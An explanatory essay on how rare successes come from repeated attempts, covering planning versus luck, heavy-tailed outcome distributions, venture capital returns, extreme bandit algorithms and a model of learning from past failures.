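# How rare successes are found through repeated attempts and feedback, and why the failures go unseen

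## What is the difference between searching for a success and gambling on one?

Some kinds of venture usually fail but occasionally succeed on a scale that makes up for all the failures. People usually study start-up companies, but research projects, novels and philanthropic grants follow much the same pattern. In 1999 two venture capital firms (investors who buy shares in young companies), Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins, each put $12.5 million into Google, which two students had founded in a field that already included Yahoo and AltaVista. Sequoia's stake was worth over $4 billion when it sold in 2005. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) also describes how other investors turned down the same chance. A partner at one of them, Bessemer Ventures, reportedly asked a friend how he could leave her house without going near the garage where the founders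 worked.

An attempt is one try at a success, such as a company, a version of a product, a grant proposal or an experiment. Each has its own cost and outcome. People disagree about why an attempt like Google succeeds. Some credit the bold pursuit of a definite plan, and some credit luck, given enough independent tries. Others describe a search, in which people use the result of each attempt to choose what to try next.

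### The plan, the lottery and the search

The best-known advocate of planning is Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and taught a course on start-ups at Stanford. A student, Blake Masters, published his notes as *Peter Thiel's CS183*, and they later turned them into the book *Zero to One*. The thirteenth class was titled "You Are Not A Lottery Ticket". Thiel admits at the outset that no experiment can settle whether success is luck, since that would mean starting Facebook a thousand times under identical conditions and counting how often it worked. His evidence, which he himself calls the weak argument, is people who succeeded more than once: Steve Jobs with Apple and Pixar, Jack Dorsey with Twitter and Square, and Elon Musk with PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX.

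Most of Thiel's case concerns how a belief in luck affects people's behaviour. Someone who thinks the future unknowable will diversify, like the student who joins every club to fill out a résumé. Someone who thinks it knowable will look for the one best thing to do and then do it. Thiel sees the same habit of diversifying in start-ups that rely on A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to different users and keep whichever does better. He grants that evolution works like that, but it took billions of years, which a start-up doesn't have. Fisher (2018), summarising the book, adds that iteration without a plan ends at a "random local optimum", a low hill from which every small step leads down, although a much higher one stands elsewhere. Thiel's counterexample is Apple, which planned its products years ahead. Rekhi, in *Peter Thiel's Anti-Lean Manifesto*, quotes him as saying, "A bad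 plan is better than no plan." Even so, Thiel allows that chance always has a role and that plans may change.

Management researchers have a more careful version of this argument. In *A Scientific Method for Startups*, Felin, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) criticize the "lean startup" method, in which founders show customers a rough early product and adjust to their feedback. They argue that customers disagree with one another, and a founder without a theory cannot tell which of them to listen to. Customers may also not know what they want when a product is really new. Felin and colleagues would have founders start with a contrarian belief about what could be true and choose experiments to test it. Because they still rely on experiments, their view is much closer to the search account than Thiel's slogans are.

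The luck account treats attempts as independent draws. The University of Calgary's *How 'random experimentation' is defining a new wave of entrepreneurs* (2026) describes research by Mohammad Keyhani and Zahra Jamshidi on "indie makers", people who often work alone and launch many small products quickly. A random draw has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5% of outcomes, so five independent draws have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of putting at least one there. The founder doesn't have to learn anything between launches. But the calculation assumes that each of the five launches has the same chance of reaching the top 5% as a single launch would have had, even though each gets perhaps a fifth of the founder's time. The founder also needs to know the distribution of outcomes to know what a place in the top 5% is worth. The calculation therefore deals with what the economist Frank Knight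 called risk, where the odds can be computed, as at a roulette wheel. Kerr and colleagues think founders mostly face what Knight called uncertainty, where the odds are unknown and even the list of possible outcomes may be unclear.

The search account is older than the start-up literature. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) compared proving a difficult theorem to finding a way through a maze. The solver tries many paths, continuing along those that show signs of progress and abandoning those that don't. Simon thought all human problem solving, however brilliant, was some mixture of trial and error and this kind of selectivity. Kerr and colleagues apply the idea to companies, arguing that founders and investors have to try things to get the knowledge a new business needs, because nobody can deduce it beforehand. Keppler, in *Why experimentation not planning makes for a successful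 startup*, gives examples of firms that ended up far from where they started. Netflix used to send DVDs by post, Slack was an online game, and YouTube was a matchmaking site.

Simon called the two ways of trying "blind" and "selective". Plainer labels are *darts* and *search*. A dart is an attempt whose result doesn't help improve the next one. A search is a series of attempts in which each result determines the next one.

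### Founders as lottery tickets, in part

The blog Slate Star Codex, reviewing *Zero to One*, has a neat reply to Thiel. Suppose a thousand founders each make a long-range plan that depends on ten yes-or-no guesses, and suppose they all guess at random. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one founder will do it. That founder becomes a billionaire and everyone's stock example of the power of planning, and nobody hears about the rest. (Statisticians call the resulting error survivorship bias: drawing conclusions from cases that passed a selection while the others are out of sight.)

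The reviewer doesn't quite believe his own reply, because Musk has carried out decade-long plans at several companies, which luck alone probably wouldn't produce. So he considers a plan with ten steps. A planner who gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole plan 35% of the time, while one who gets each step right 70% of the time completes it less than 3% of the time. The numbers are made up, but they show how both sides can have a point. A modest difference in skill makes success about twelve times as likely, yet the better planner still fails about two times in three.

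Repeat founders are also weaker evidence of skill than they look. A first success brings money, contacts and reputation that help the next company, so the successes are not independent tests of skill. Thiel mentions this objection and finds it odd to say that Jobs or Musk just got lucky. But they could be skilled and still have had an easier start with the second company than with the first.

Investors' forecasts are also some evidence against foresight. Kerr and colleagues obtained the records of a large, successful venture capital firm whose partners had scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual return multiple was 0.1, which makes the scores almost useless as predictions. However, the firm had already rejected the companies it thought hopeless, and that lowers any such correlation. Founders may also foresee what investors can't,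 since Thiel's point about secret plans is that outsiders value them at zero. The finding is good evidence that investors can't pick the winner from a shortlist, but only indirect evidence about what founders can foresee.

### How much to stake, and whether to learn

Arguments about boldness and luck tend to confuse how much goes into a single attempt with whether its result changes the next one.

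The first is a question about variance. The *expected value* of an attempt is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Its *variance* measures how widely those outcomes spread around the average. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars. Suppose a gambler has $1,000 and can make bets that pay a hundred times the stake with probability 1%. If she puts everything on one bet, her expected payout is $1,000, the standard deviation is about $9,950, and she has a 99% chance of losing everything. If she makes a hundred independent bets of $10, the expected payout is still $1,000, but the standard deviation falls to about $995 and she has a 63% chance of at least one win. She is still gambling, but splitting the stake has cut the variance to a hundredth of what it was without changing the expected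 value.

High variance is more useful when bad outcomes can be discarded. bensu, in *High Variance Management*, gives the example of a Broadway dancer who proposes a spectacular jump that she would get wrong half the time. The choreographer refuses because a mistake on stage spoils the show, but a film crew can shoot the jump until it works and keep that take. MacIver (2014), in *The virtue of high variance approaches*, notes that someone choosing alone should choose the strategy with the highest average, then considers several people working on the same problem. Suppose ten people try separately, only the best result counts, and results follow a bell curve. The best of the ten is then on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A method with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 therefore gives a best result of about 3.1, compared with about 2.5 for a method with mean 1 and standard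 deviation 1.

None of that involves learning. Put the two questions side by side and there are four cases, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

| | The result changes the next attempt | The result teaches nothing usable |
|---|---|---|
| **Small stake** | A baker makes a loaf every Sunday and changes one thing in the recipe each time | A job-seeker sends the same application to sixty employers, none of whom replies |
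| **Large stake** | A farmer sows the whole farm with one variety of wheat and chooses next year's by the harvest | A couple sell their house to open a restaurant, with nothing left if it closes |

The job-seeker is throwing darts, while the couple have made a *bold stake* by putting most of what they own into a single attempt. The two approaches are opposites in variance, and people often see one as timid and the other as brave, but neither uses what is learned from one attempt to improve the next. The couple will learn a lot about restaurants but have no money left to apply it. The farmer and the baker are both searching, though the farmer's search is slower and far more dangerous because one bad year could end it.

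Real cases often combine searching and gambling. The blogger Kuhn reports that about 95% of his early posts were forgettable and a few were big hits, a heavy-tailed distribution in which rare outcomes make up much of the total. Eight years later he can mostly avoid writing complete duds, so his posts were never quite pure gambles. But his best recent posts still do far better than the rest, which suggests that he has learned what to avoid faster than he has learned how to write a hit.

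### A lock that clicks

A smaller version of an example from Simon shows how much the second question matters. A lock has five dials with ten settings each, which makes 100,000 combinations. A thief who guesses combinations at random, without keeping a record, needs 100,000 tries on average. Keeping a record and never repeating a failed combination only halves that number.

Now suppose the lock is faulty, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The thief can then set the dials one at a time. The right setting is equally likely to be any of the ten, so finding it takes (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 tries on average, and 10 at worst. Five dials take 27.5 tries on average and 50 at most. Simon's safe had ten dials of a hundred settings, and the clicks cut the average number of tries from fifty billion billion to about five hundred.

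The click lets the thief keep the dials he has got right and work on the rest, though he is no luckier or braver than before and each try takes the same effort. Without it, a combination with four dials right looks exactly like one with none right. His search also illustrates a distinction that comes up throughout this subject. *Exploring* means trying new options to learn about them, as the thief does with a dial that hasn't clicked yet. *Exploiting* means using the best option known so far, as he does when he leaves a clicked dial alone.

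In a real venture, the click is a *reward signal*, an observable result that shows, before much time or money is spent, whether an attempt is closer to success. For a new product, it might be strangers paying for a crude version, or the first users still being there a month later. In a laboratory, it might be a trace of the compound the chemist wants. Compliments from friends are a weak signal, since friends would offer them either way.

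Signals usually cost something, and Kerr and colleagues calculate what one can be worth. A project costs $110 to launch and has a 1% chance of paying $10,000, so its expected value is $100 − $110 = −$10, and nobody should fund it. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of passing a test, and a 10% chance of working if it passes. Its overall chance is still 1%, but once it has passed it is worth $1,000 − $110 = $890. Since it passes one time in ten, the test is worth buying at any price below $89. Splitting her $1,000 did not change the gambler's expected value, but the test raises the investor's, provided the investor stops after a bad result and saves the $110.

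Finding a successful venture is harder than opening a lock by listening for clicks, because the choices interact. The right price depends on the product, and the right product depends on the customer, so a founder who gets one right may undo it by changing another. Customer feedback is also noisy, as Felin and colleagues argue. A plan can help because, as Simon noted, selectivity comes from previous experience as well as from feedback. A founder with a good theory of the market knows which choices to try first and which feedback to believe.

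March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, observed that the returns from exploring are less certain than those from exploiting and arrive later. An organisation that follows its quickest and clearest feedback will therefore drift towards what it already does well, and can become so competent at an inferior activity that it never gives a better one a fair trial. This is how an organisation gets stuck on Thiel's low hill, and it is a serious objection to careless searching. March also warns that organisations that only explore spend resources on experiments without getting much benefit, and collect half-developed ideas.

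Sometimes an attempt gives no early feedback. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often right about which technologies will arrive but almost always wrong about when, and that the only way to invest in many ideas is to go all in and launch a company. The founder then gets the first informative result only after spending the money. For that founder, the company is a single expensive gamble, though the next person with the same idea may learn from it.

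## Why do a few attempts bring most of the gains?

Sequoia's $12.5 million investment in Google returned more than 300 times that amount. The firm could have lost the same sum on each of 300 other companies and still made a profit. Few things in ordinary life vary that much. Kuhn calculates that if heights were distributed like incomes, Elon Musk, who made $121 billion in 2021, would be about 85,000 km tall, roughly a quarter of the way to the moon.

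### What makes a tail heavy

Kuhn's rule of thumb is that a distribution has a heavy tail if its top few percent of outcomes are many times larger than the typical outcome. The standard mathematical model is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance of an outcome above some large value x is C/x^α. The constant C sets the scale, and α is the *tail index*. A smaller index means a heavier tail.

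The index determines what share of the values above a given level are also above twice that level. If company values follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.5, about 35% of the companies worth more than $10 million are worth more than $20 million (because 1/2^1.5 is about 0.35), about 35% of those are worth more than $40 million, and so on for each further doubling. With an index of 1.1, the share is 47%. A normal distribution, the bell curve, thins out far faster. About one value in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean, but only about one in 700 of those is more than four above it. A Pareto distribution has infinite variance when the index is 2 or less, and its mean is also infinite when the index is 1 or less.

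The distribution of outcomes depends largely on how the causes of success combine. If an outcome is the sum of many independent contributions, none of them dominant, it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. If the contributions multiply, their logarithms add, so the logarithm of the outcome is approximately normal. The outcome is then approximately *log-normal*, with a much longer upper tail.

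Suppose a venture depends on ten things, such as the product, the price and the timing, and each is equally likely to score 2 or ½. If the scores add, totals run from 5 to 20, and the 5.5% of ventures that score 2 on at least eight things account for 7.6% of the total value. If the scores multiply, the median venture is worth 1, the best is worth 1,024, and the same 5.5% account for 68% of the value. Kuhn gives the real example of global health, where a programme's value is roughly the severity of the disease times the effect of the treatment, divided by the cost of treating one person.

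Self-reinforcing growth gives a true Pareto tail, heavier than the log-normal. Suppose that each year 35% of the companies still growing double in size and the rest stop growing for good. Then 35% of companies at least double, 12% at least quadruple, and the sizes follow a Pareto pattern with index 1.5. Kuhn's blog showed some of this self-reinforcement. Its second hit brought in a reader, Dan Luu, who began submitting Kuhn's posts to the site Hacker News, and about five more of them did well as a result. One success raised the odds of the next, so the posts were not quite independent draws.

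### What more attempts buy

The expected best of n attempts grows at very different speeds depending on the tail of the distribution, as the table shows for three cases. Values in the normal row are in standard deviations above the mean, the exponential has a mean of 1, and the Pareto has an index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1.

| Distribution | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
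| Normal | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Exponential | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 58 | 268 | 1,243 |

According to *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021), the best of n attempts grows like the logarithm of n when tails are exponential, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds the same amount. For tails close to Pareto, *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026, first presented in 2014) shows that the expected best is approximately (Cn)^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function. Only n^(1/α) changes with the number of attempts, so when α is 1.5, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the expected best by 100^(1/1.5), or about 21.5.

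That is a large gain, but it takes a hundred times as many attempts. Someone who keeps only the best result gets less and less per attempt, while someone who keeps every result, such as an investor, gets a total that grows in proportion to n. The averages in the Pareto row are also higher than the result of a typical run, because a few extraordinary runs pull them up. The best of 100 draws is 58 on average, but half the time it is below 28.

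The indie maker with five launches had a 23% chance of at least one result in the top 5%. With 59 draws, the chance passes 95%. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015) call this the rule of 59 in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*. The value of such a result depends on the distribution's tail. In a normal distribution, the top 5% starts 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.1% starts at 3.1, so a result at the first threshold is about halfway to the second. In the Pareto distribution in the table, the top 5% starts at 7.4 and the top 0.1% at 100.

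### Venture returns

Many of the best-known figures concern Y Combinator, a programme that gives very young start-ups a small investment and a few months of advice. In *Black Swan Farming* (2012), its co-founder Paul Graham put the total value of the companies it had funded at about $10 billion, with Dropbox and Airbnb making up about three quarters. By November 2021, according to Kuhn, there were 3,200 companies, together worth $575 billion, and the top five (Airbnb, Stripe, Coinbase, DoorDash and Instacart) made up about 65% of that. The others averaged roughly $60 million each, and the median was probably lower still.

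Y Combinator's *Press & Media* page has newer totals. It lists over 5,000 companies and gives their combined value as over $800 billion in one place and over $600 billion in another. More than 100 of them, about 2%, are worth over $1 billion. Y Combinator's older *YC Stats* listed eight such companies out of about 940, or under 1%, and only 177 of the 940 had dissolved. A company that still exists has not necessarily repaid its investors. The dollar figures are valuations, many of them set by a private sale of a few shares, and they cover whole companies, of which Y Combinator owns a small part.

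Venture capital investors used to have a rule of thumb, "1/3, 1/3, 1/3". The venture capitalist Fred Wilson expected to lose everything on a third of his investments, roughly get his money back on another third, and make most of his returns on the rest. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, compared the rule with a study by the investment firm Correlation Ventures of over 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013, which showed that the rule was too optimistic. About 65% of the financings returned less than the money invested, and only 4% returned more than ten times that amount, according to Levine (2020), in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*.

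*Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reports that about 6% of investments, with 4.5% of the money, produced about 60% of the returns. The data cover hundreds of venture funds since 1985 and come from Horsley Bridge, which invests in such funds. In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the top fraction p of outcomes holds p^(1 − 1/α) of the total, so these figures imply an α of about 1.2. The 2021 figures for Y Combinator imply about 1.07. Both estimates are rough because they depend on a few companies and real returns may not follow a Pareto distribution exactly.

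Fund returns are much less skewed than the returns of single companies, because each fund holds many companies. For funds that started in 2017, Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* divides each fund's value, both paid out and still held, by the money its investors put in. The median ratio was 1.89, and the top tenth of funds had ratios of at least 4.08, a little over twice the median.

### More draws and a different filter

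Kuhn therefore advises people to take more samples. Shoppers can reasonably look at two or three apples and take the best, because the best apple in the bin is only slightly better. But he thinks people stop far too early when they look for jobs, employees or partners, where the difference between the 99th percentile and the 99.9th may be as large as the difference between the 90th and the 99th. He also thinks most people spend too long polishing one sample, such as a blog post, when they could be writing another.

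Kuhn's other piece of advice is to filter for "maybe amazing" rather than "probably good". Faults are easier to see than exceptional strengths, so most filters end up screening out faults. On a dating app, bad grammar is easier to spot than a talent for talking through conflicts. Many companies let any interviewer veto a candidate, which favours people with no serious weaknesses. Kuhn gives the example of Drew Durbin, the chief executive of Wave, where Kuhn worked. He calls Durbin the strongest leader he has worked with, but some people found Durbin hard to understand, and Kuhn thinks at least one interviewer at another company would probably have turned him down.

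Graham had made the same argument for investors. It is hard to turn down teams that seem likely to succeed, but a modest success hardly affects an investor's returns. Suppose one team has a 50% chance of returning three times the investment and no chance of more, while another has a 1% chance of returning a thousand times and will otherwise return nothing. The second will almost certainly fail, but it returns 10 times the investment on average, compared with 1.5 times for the first. Graham adds that the chance of a huge success is not a fixed fraction of the chance of any success, so an investor can't find teams like the second by picking those most likely to succeed.

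Graham also tried to work out how much risk Y Combinator should take. Its biggest winners could return 10,000 times the investment, so it could fund a thousand complete failures for each winner and still come out ten times ahead. He concluded that it could take at least ten times as much risk as the investors at its Demo Day, where the start-ups present themselves. It would then fund ten times as many companies as those investors would, so only 10% of its companies would appeal to them. He raised that share to 30% by assuming, generously, that Y Combinator triples the value of a start-up. When he had last counted, in summer 2010, 33 of the 35 companies that tried to raise money had succeeded. He admitted that Y Combinator would never let the share fall to 30%, because everyone, including its own partners, would think it had lost its touch.

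This calculation is weak because it assumes the additional companies would be like the ones already funded. Y Combinator chooses the applicants it likes best, so if its judgement is any good, the next thousand will contain fewer winners. Funding more companies is profitable as long as each one added has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning 10,000 times the money, but nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000 by interviewing the founders.

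Experience doesn't settle it quickly either. An investor who funds a thousand companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a huge winner, still has a 37% chance of finding none. Averages can also be misleading: a Pareto distribution with index 1.1 and a smallest value of 1 has a mean of 11, but the average of 100 draws is usually less than half that, because the sample lacks the rare large values that raise the mean. After rejecting many candidates at Wave, Kuhn and his colleagues set their hiring bar too low, and raised it only after they had found some excellent people. But a bad hiring process also produces a long run of rejections, and Kuhn concedes that often the only way to tell whether a process is working is to reason about whether its filter selects for what matters.

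Kuhn's advice to draw more samples also assumes that a second sample takes about the same resources as a little more work on the first. This is true of blog posts but less true of companies. How to divide a fixed budget between many small tests and a few large ones is a separate problem.

### Living off the middle

*For startups, there's more than just hits and misses* (Wilson, 2010) argues that start-up returns follow a power law (another name for the Pareto pattern), with plenty of outcomes between complete failure and becoming the next Google. Wilson was responding to some investors who had begun to describe returns as bimodal, with companies ending up at one extreme or the other. In that case, an investor would have to be in every deal to be sure of catching the winner. From 1990 to 2005, Wilson saw only one investment return a hundred times the money invested, and his partner had led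 it. He says he still built an excellent record by keeping complete failures below a third, limiting the money in bad investments, getting a decent return from the middle third, and putting more into the winners.

He is right about the shape of the distribution, but how much the middle is worth depends on the tail index. If the index is 1.5, the top 1% of companies hold 22% of the value, so most of it is still available to an investor who misses all of them. At 1.2, the figure for the Horsley Bridge data, the top 1% hold 46%, and at 1.07 they hold 74%. Suppose a group of funds like those in the Horsley Bridge data had doubled its money overall. Without the 6% of investments that brought 60% of the returns, it would have recovered about 84 cents on the dollar. To profit from the middle alone, then, a fund has to choose much better than average, which Wilson may well have done.

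Dixon's data bear on the objection more directly. He compared funds by overall performance and found a U-shaped curve for losses. Bad funds lost money on many investments and good funds on fewer, but great funds lost money more often than good ones. Among investments that returned more than ten times the money, the average return was about 20 times for good funds and almost 70 times for great ones. Dixon takes this as support for seeking very large returns, even if that means more losses. But sorting funds by how well they did would produce some of the U by itself. If some funds gamble and others are careful, with the same average result, the lucky gamblers will rank at the top, the unlucky ones at the bottom, and the careful funds in between. So the curve shows that a fund can lose often and still be among the best, but not that losing more often would raise its expected return.

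By 2019 Wilson had moved closer to Graham's view. In *The Hit Rate* (2019), a post on his blog AVC, he wrote that the key to venture returns is the share of invested dollars that return ten times or more, a measure he took from Correlation Ventures. Graham says he once tried to persuade Wilson to fund Airbnb but couldn't.

CFA Institute (2026) argues that cutting failures by 10% meaningfully raises a portfolio's return, and so does paying a little less for each company. Suppose a fund makes 100 equal investments, of which 65 return nothing, 31 return twice the money and 4 return thirty times. (The proportions come from the Correlation data, but the multiples are invented.) The fund gets back 1.82 times its money. If it rescued a tenth of the failures, so that 6.5 of them returned 1.5 times the money, the total would rise by about 5%. If one of the 31 companies returned thirty times the money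 instead of twice, the total would rise by about 15%. The fund would have to rescue nearly nineteen failures to match that one extra winner. Avoiding losses is therefore worthwhile if it is easy and if the filter that screens out failures doesn't also screen out winners.

CFA Institute's argument about price is stronger. Kuhn reports that venture capitalists happily pay prices that seem absurd for the best companies, because they believe that being in the winner is all that matters. But an investor who pays 10% less per share gets 11% more shares for the same money in every company, including the winners. The discount is a bad deal only if haggling makes the investor miss more than about a tenth of the winners.

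Wilson's best point may be that investors shouldn't try to do every deal because almost nobody can. The formulas for the best of n draws assume that anyone can draw from the whole distribution, but an investor whom the most promising founders turn away draws from one with fewer potential big successes.

### Searching for the heaviest tail

An investor receives the sum of many attempts, while a founder has only one company. For a chemist looking for a single drug, only the best result counts. The computer scientists Vincent Cicirello and Stephen Smith studied this last case in 2005 as a variant of the *multi-armed bandit*. In the standard bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. Each pull is one attempt and shows only that machine's result. To maximise total winnings, the gambler should find the machine with the highest mean payout. In an *extreme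 bandit* problem, where only the largest single payout counts, the gambler should usually look for the machine whose payouts have the heaviest tail.

Carpentier and Valko used three simulated machines to compare looking for the highest mean with looking for the heaviest tail. The first paid out according to a Pareto distribution with index 1.5, so its mean was 3. The second paid nothing 80% of the time and otherwise followed a Pareto distribution with index 1.1, which gave it a mean of only 2.2 but the heaviest tail. The third had an index of 3 and mattered little. Over 10,000 pulls, the expected best payout is about 1,240 from the first machine and about 10,500 from the second. A standard bandit algorithm, which looks for the highest mean, settled on the first machine and did worse than their algorithm, which looks for the heaviest tail. In another test, where one machine had both the highest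 mean and the heaviest tail, the standard algorithm found that machine sooner.

They measure performance by *extreme regret*. It is the expected best result from pulling the best single machine throughout, minus the expected best result that the algorithm actually gets. If n is the number of pulls, I_t is the machine that the algorithm chooses at pull t, and X_{k,t} is the payout of machine k at that pull, the regret is

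max_k E[max_t X_{k,t}] − E[max_t X_{I_t,t}].

As a run gets longer, an algorithm does well in the weak sense if this gap becomes negligible relative to the best possible result, and in the strong sense if the gap itself shrinks to zero.

The easiest algorithm to follow comes from *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022). It explores for a while and then commits to one machine. With three machines and 10,000 pulls, the paper's recommended settings are roughly as follows.

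1. Pull each machine 765 times, and divide its results into 85 batches of 9.
2. Write down the largest result in each batch, which leaves 85 maxima per machine.
3. Take the median of those 85 maxima.
4. Spend the remaining 7,700 or so pulls on the machine with the highest median.

Comparing the single largest result from each machine is unreliable, because one lucky draw from a light-tailed machine can beat everything the heavy-tailed one has produced so far. The chance of such a mistake falls only slowly as the sample grows, and more slowly still when the tail indices are close. Taking the median of the maxima from many batches limits the effect of a freak result, which can change only one of those maxima. Baudry and colleagues prove that, once the batches are large enough, the chance of choosing wrongly falls exponentially with the number of batches.

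The batch size needed depends on the machines. Batches of three are enough for two Pareto machines with indices 1.5 and 2, but the method fails on Carpentier and Valko's three machines at these settings. In a batch of 9 pulls, the median best result is about 5.7 for the first machine and about 2.5 for the one that usually returns nothing, so the algorithm commits to the first machine. The other machine has the heavier tail, but its median best result becomes the larger of the two only when the batch has about 290 pulls. Baudry and colleagues also found this case difficult. They report that using the 90th percentile of the maxima instead of the median helped, and by the same arithmetic it would reduce the necessary batch to about 44 pulls.

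Carpentier and Valko's ExtremeHunter algorithm and a simpler relative of it performed best on these machines. ExtremeHunter estimates each machine's tail index and scale, then pulls the machine with the highest optimistic estimate of its expected best result. Achab, Clémençon, Garivier and colleagues (2017), in *Max K-armed bandit*, later proved that ExtremeHunter's regret shrinks to zero over long runs if the tails are close enough to Pareto. But the user has to tell the algorithm beforehand how close to Pareto the tails are, which provably can't be learned from the data alone.

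Other methods assume less but can get stuck on a worse machine. Bhatt and colleagues' algorithm nearly always pulls the machine that currently looks best, and otherwise picks one at random, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. Baudry and colleagues tested it on five Pareto machines in runs of 50,000 pulls, and in at least a quarter of the runs it pulled the best machine fewer than 35 times. This is probably because, at the setting they used, it makes only about nine random pulls per run, or fewer than two per machine, so the best machine is rarely tried again if it starts badly.

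Nishihara and colleagues show that some of the difficulty cannot be removed. In the standard problem, the best machine is the same however long the gambler plays, but in the extreme problem it can change with the number of pulls. Sometimes a mix of machines is better than any single one. Suppose one machine always pays 0.5, and another pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. With two pulls, the expected best payout is 0.5 from the safe machine alone, about 0.44 from the risky one alone, and 0.625 from one pull of each.

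They then prove that every algorithm has some set of K machines on which, at arbitrarily long horizons, it needs about K times as many pulls to do as well as someone who knew the best machine and played only that one. A gambler who pulls the machines in turn never needs more than K times as many, so in the worst case a clever algorithm has no advantage over taking turns. To build the bad case, they create a series of prizes, each much better and much rarer than the one before, and assign each prize to a machine at random. The prizes already won therefore give no clue to which machine holds the next one. Real tails are probably more regular than that. But an investor who uses a record of tenfold successes to decide where to look for a thousandfold one assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the record.

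## What does feedback add to trying again?

The bandit algorithms learn which machine to pull, but pulling never improves a machine. Someone who tries again after a failure can also change what she is trying. A scientist whose grant application fails can keep the budget the reviewers liked and rewrite the research plan they didn't. *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model of this process and tests it on records of grant applications, start-ups and attacks by armed groups.

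The study began with two simple accounts of how failures lead to success, and the records fitted neither. If success is pure chance, later attempts are no better than earlier ones, and streaks of failure become exponentially rarer as they get longer. With an 80% chance of failing each time, 11% of people fail ten times in a row and about 1% fail twenty times. If people learn from each failure, later attempts should be better and long streaks rarer still. In the records, attempts did get better, but the streaks were longer than chance predicts.

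### Copying the best of the last few attempts

In the model, an attempt has many components, each with its own score between 0 and 1. The components of a grant application might include the budget, the preliminary data and the plan for storing results. To prepare the next attempt, the applicant goes through the components one at a time.

1. She looks at her last k attempts and finds the best version of the component. Call its score x*.
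2. With probability (1 − x*)^α, she writes a new version. This takes one unit of time, and the new score is a random number between 0 and 1, so it may be worse.
3. Otherwise she copies the best version, which takes no time and keeps the score x*.

The positive number α describes how readily she leaves decent work alone. If α is 0.6, she rewrites a component scoring 0.5 about 66% of the time, one scoring 0.9 about 25% of the time, and one scoring 0.99 about 6% of the time.

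When k is 0, she consults nothing and writes everything from scratch. Her average score stays at 0.5 and each attempt takes as long as the one before, as in the chance account. When k is unlimited, she never loses her best version of anything. Her scores rise, so she rewrites less, and the time the nth attempt takes falls as n^(−γ), where γ = α/(α + 1). This is the usual shape of a learning curve, which engineers call Wright's law after a 1936 study of how the cost of aeroplanes falls as a factory builds more of them.

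Remembering old attempts doesn't help without some way to score them. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), shows that if applicants reuse old components without regard to their scores, the average score stays at 0.5. This is because they are as likely to keep bad work as good work. The average also stays at 0.5 if they know all the scores but never reuse anything.

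### The threshold between stagnation and progress

In the model, people keep improving only if the number of past attempts they consult exceeds a threshold, k* = 1/α. If α is 0.6, the threshold is 1.67, so they need to consult at least their last two attempts.

The threshold exists because good work has to survive long enough to be useful. Suppose the applicant has a component scoring 0.99, which she rewrites 6.3% of the time. If she consults only her last attempt, a single rewrite loses the component, because she then sees only the new version, which is almost certainly worse. This happens after about 16 attempts on average. If she consults the last two, she can still see the good version after one rewrite. She loses it only by rewriting twice in a row, which takes about 270 attempts on average.

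| Past attempts consulted (k), with α = 0.6 | Average attempts before she forgets a 0.99 version | Long-run exponent γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She never reuses it | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 270 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4,200 | 0.375 |
| All | She never forgets it | 0.375 |

Better versions last longer, and their lifetimes approximately follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 1/(kα). The mean lifetime is infinite when k is at least k*, because the index is then 1 or less, and finite below that threshold. With α at 0.6 and k at 1, the average version lasts 2.5 attempts, so the applicant loses good work about as fast as she produces it. Her average score rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 and then stops rising, though she still rewrites 40% of her components on every attempt. Above the threshold, an occasional excellent version lasts long enough for the other components to improve too. Yin and colleagues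 call the region below the threshold stagnation and the region above it progression.

Beyond a second threshold, at k* + 1, consulting more attempts makes no difference to the long-run rate. Someone with a 0.99 version takes about 1,600 attempts on average to write a better one. If she consults three attempts, she usually writes the better version before she forgets the old one, so she does as well as someone who remembers everything. This may be why learning curves appear in so many industries, including those where people can't keep track of every past failure.

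Two applicants near the lower threshold can therefore have the same talent and the same first score and still end up far apart, because one consults two old attempts and the other only one. Yin compared this to water and ice at 0 °C, where a small change in temperature turns one into the other (Northwestern University, 2019). The comparison is right about the very long run but exaggerates what happens in a career. Just above the threshold, γ is 1 − 1/(kα). If kα is 1.1, γ is only 0.09, and the hundredth attempt, which hardly anyone reaches, still takes about two thirds as long as the first.

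A low k doesn't necessarily mean that someone is careless. An idea from four proposals ago may be useless because another laboratory has published it, and an old tactic may be useless because it prompted tighter security. Yin and colleagues use a single number, k, to represent memory, organisation and a changing world together, which keeps the model simple but makes k hard to measure or act on.

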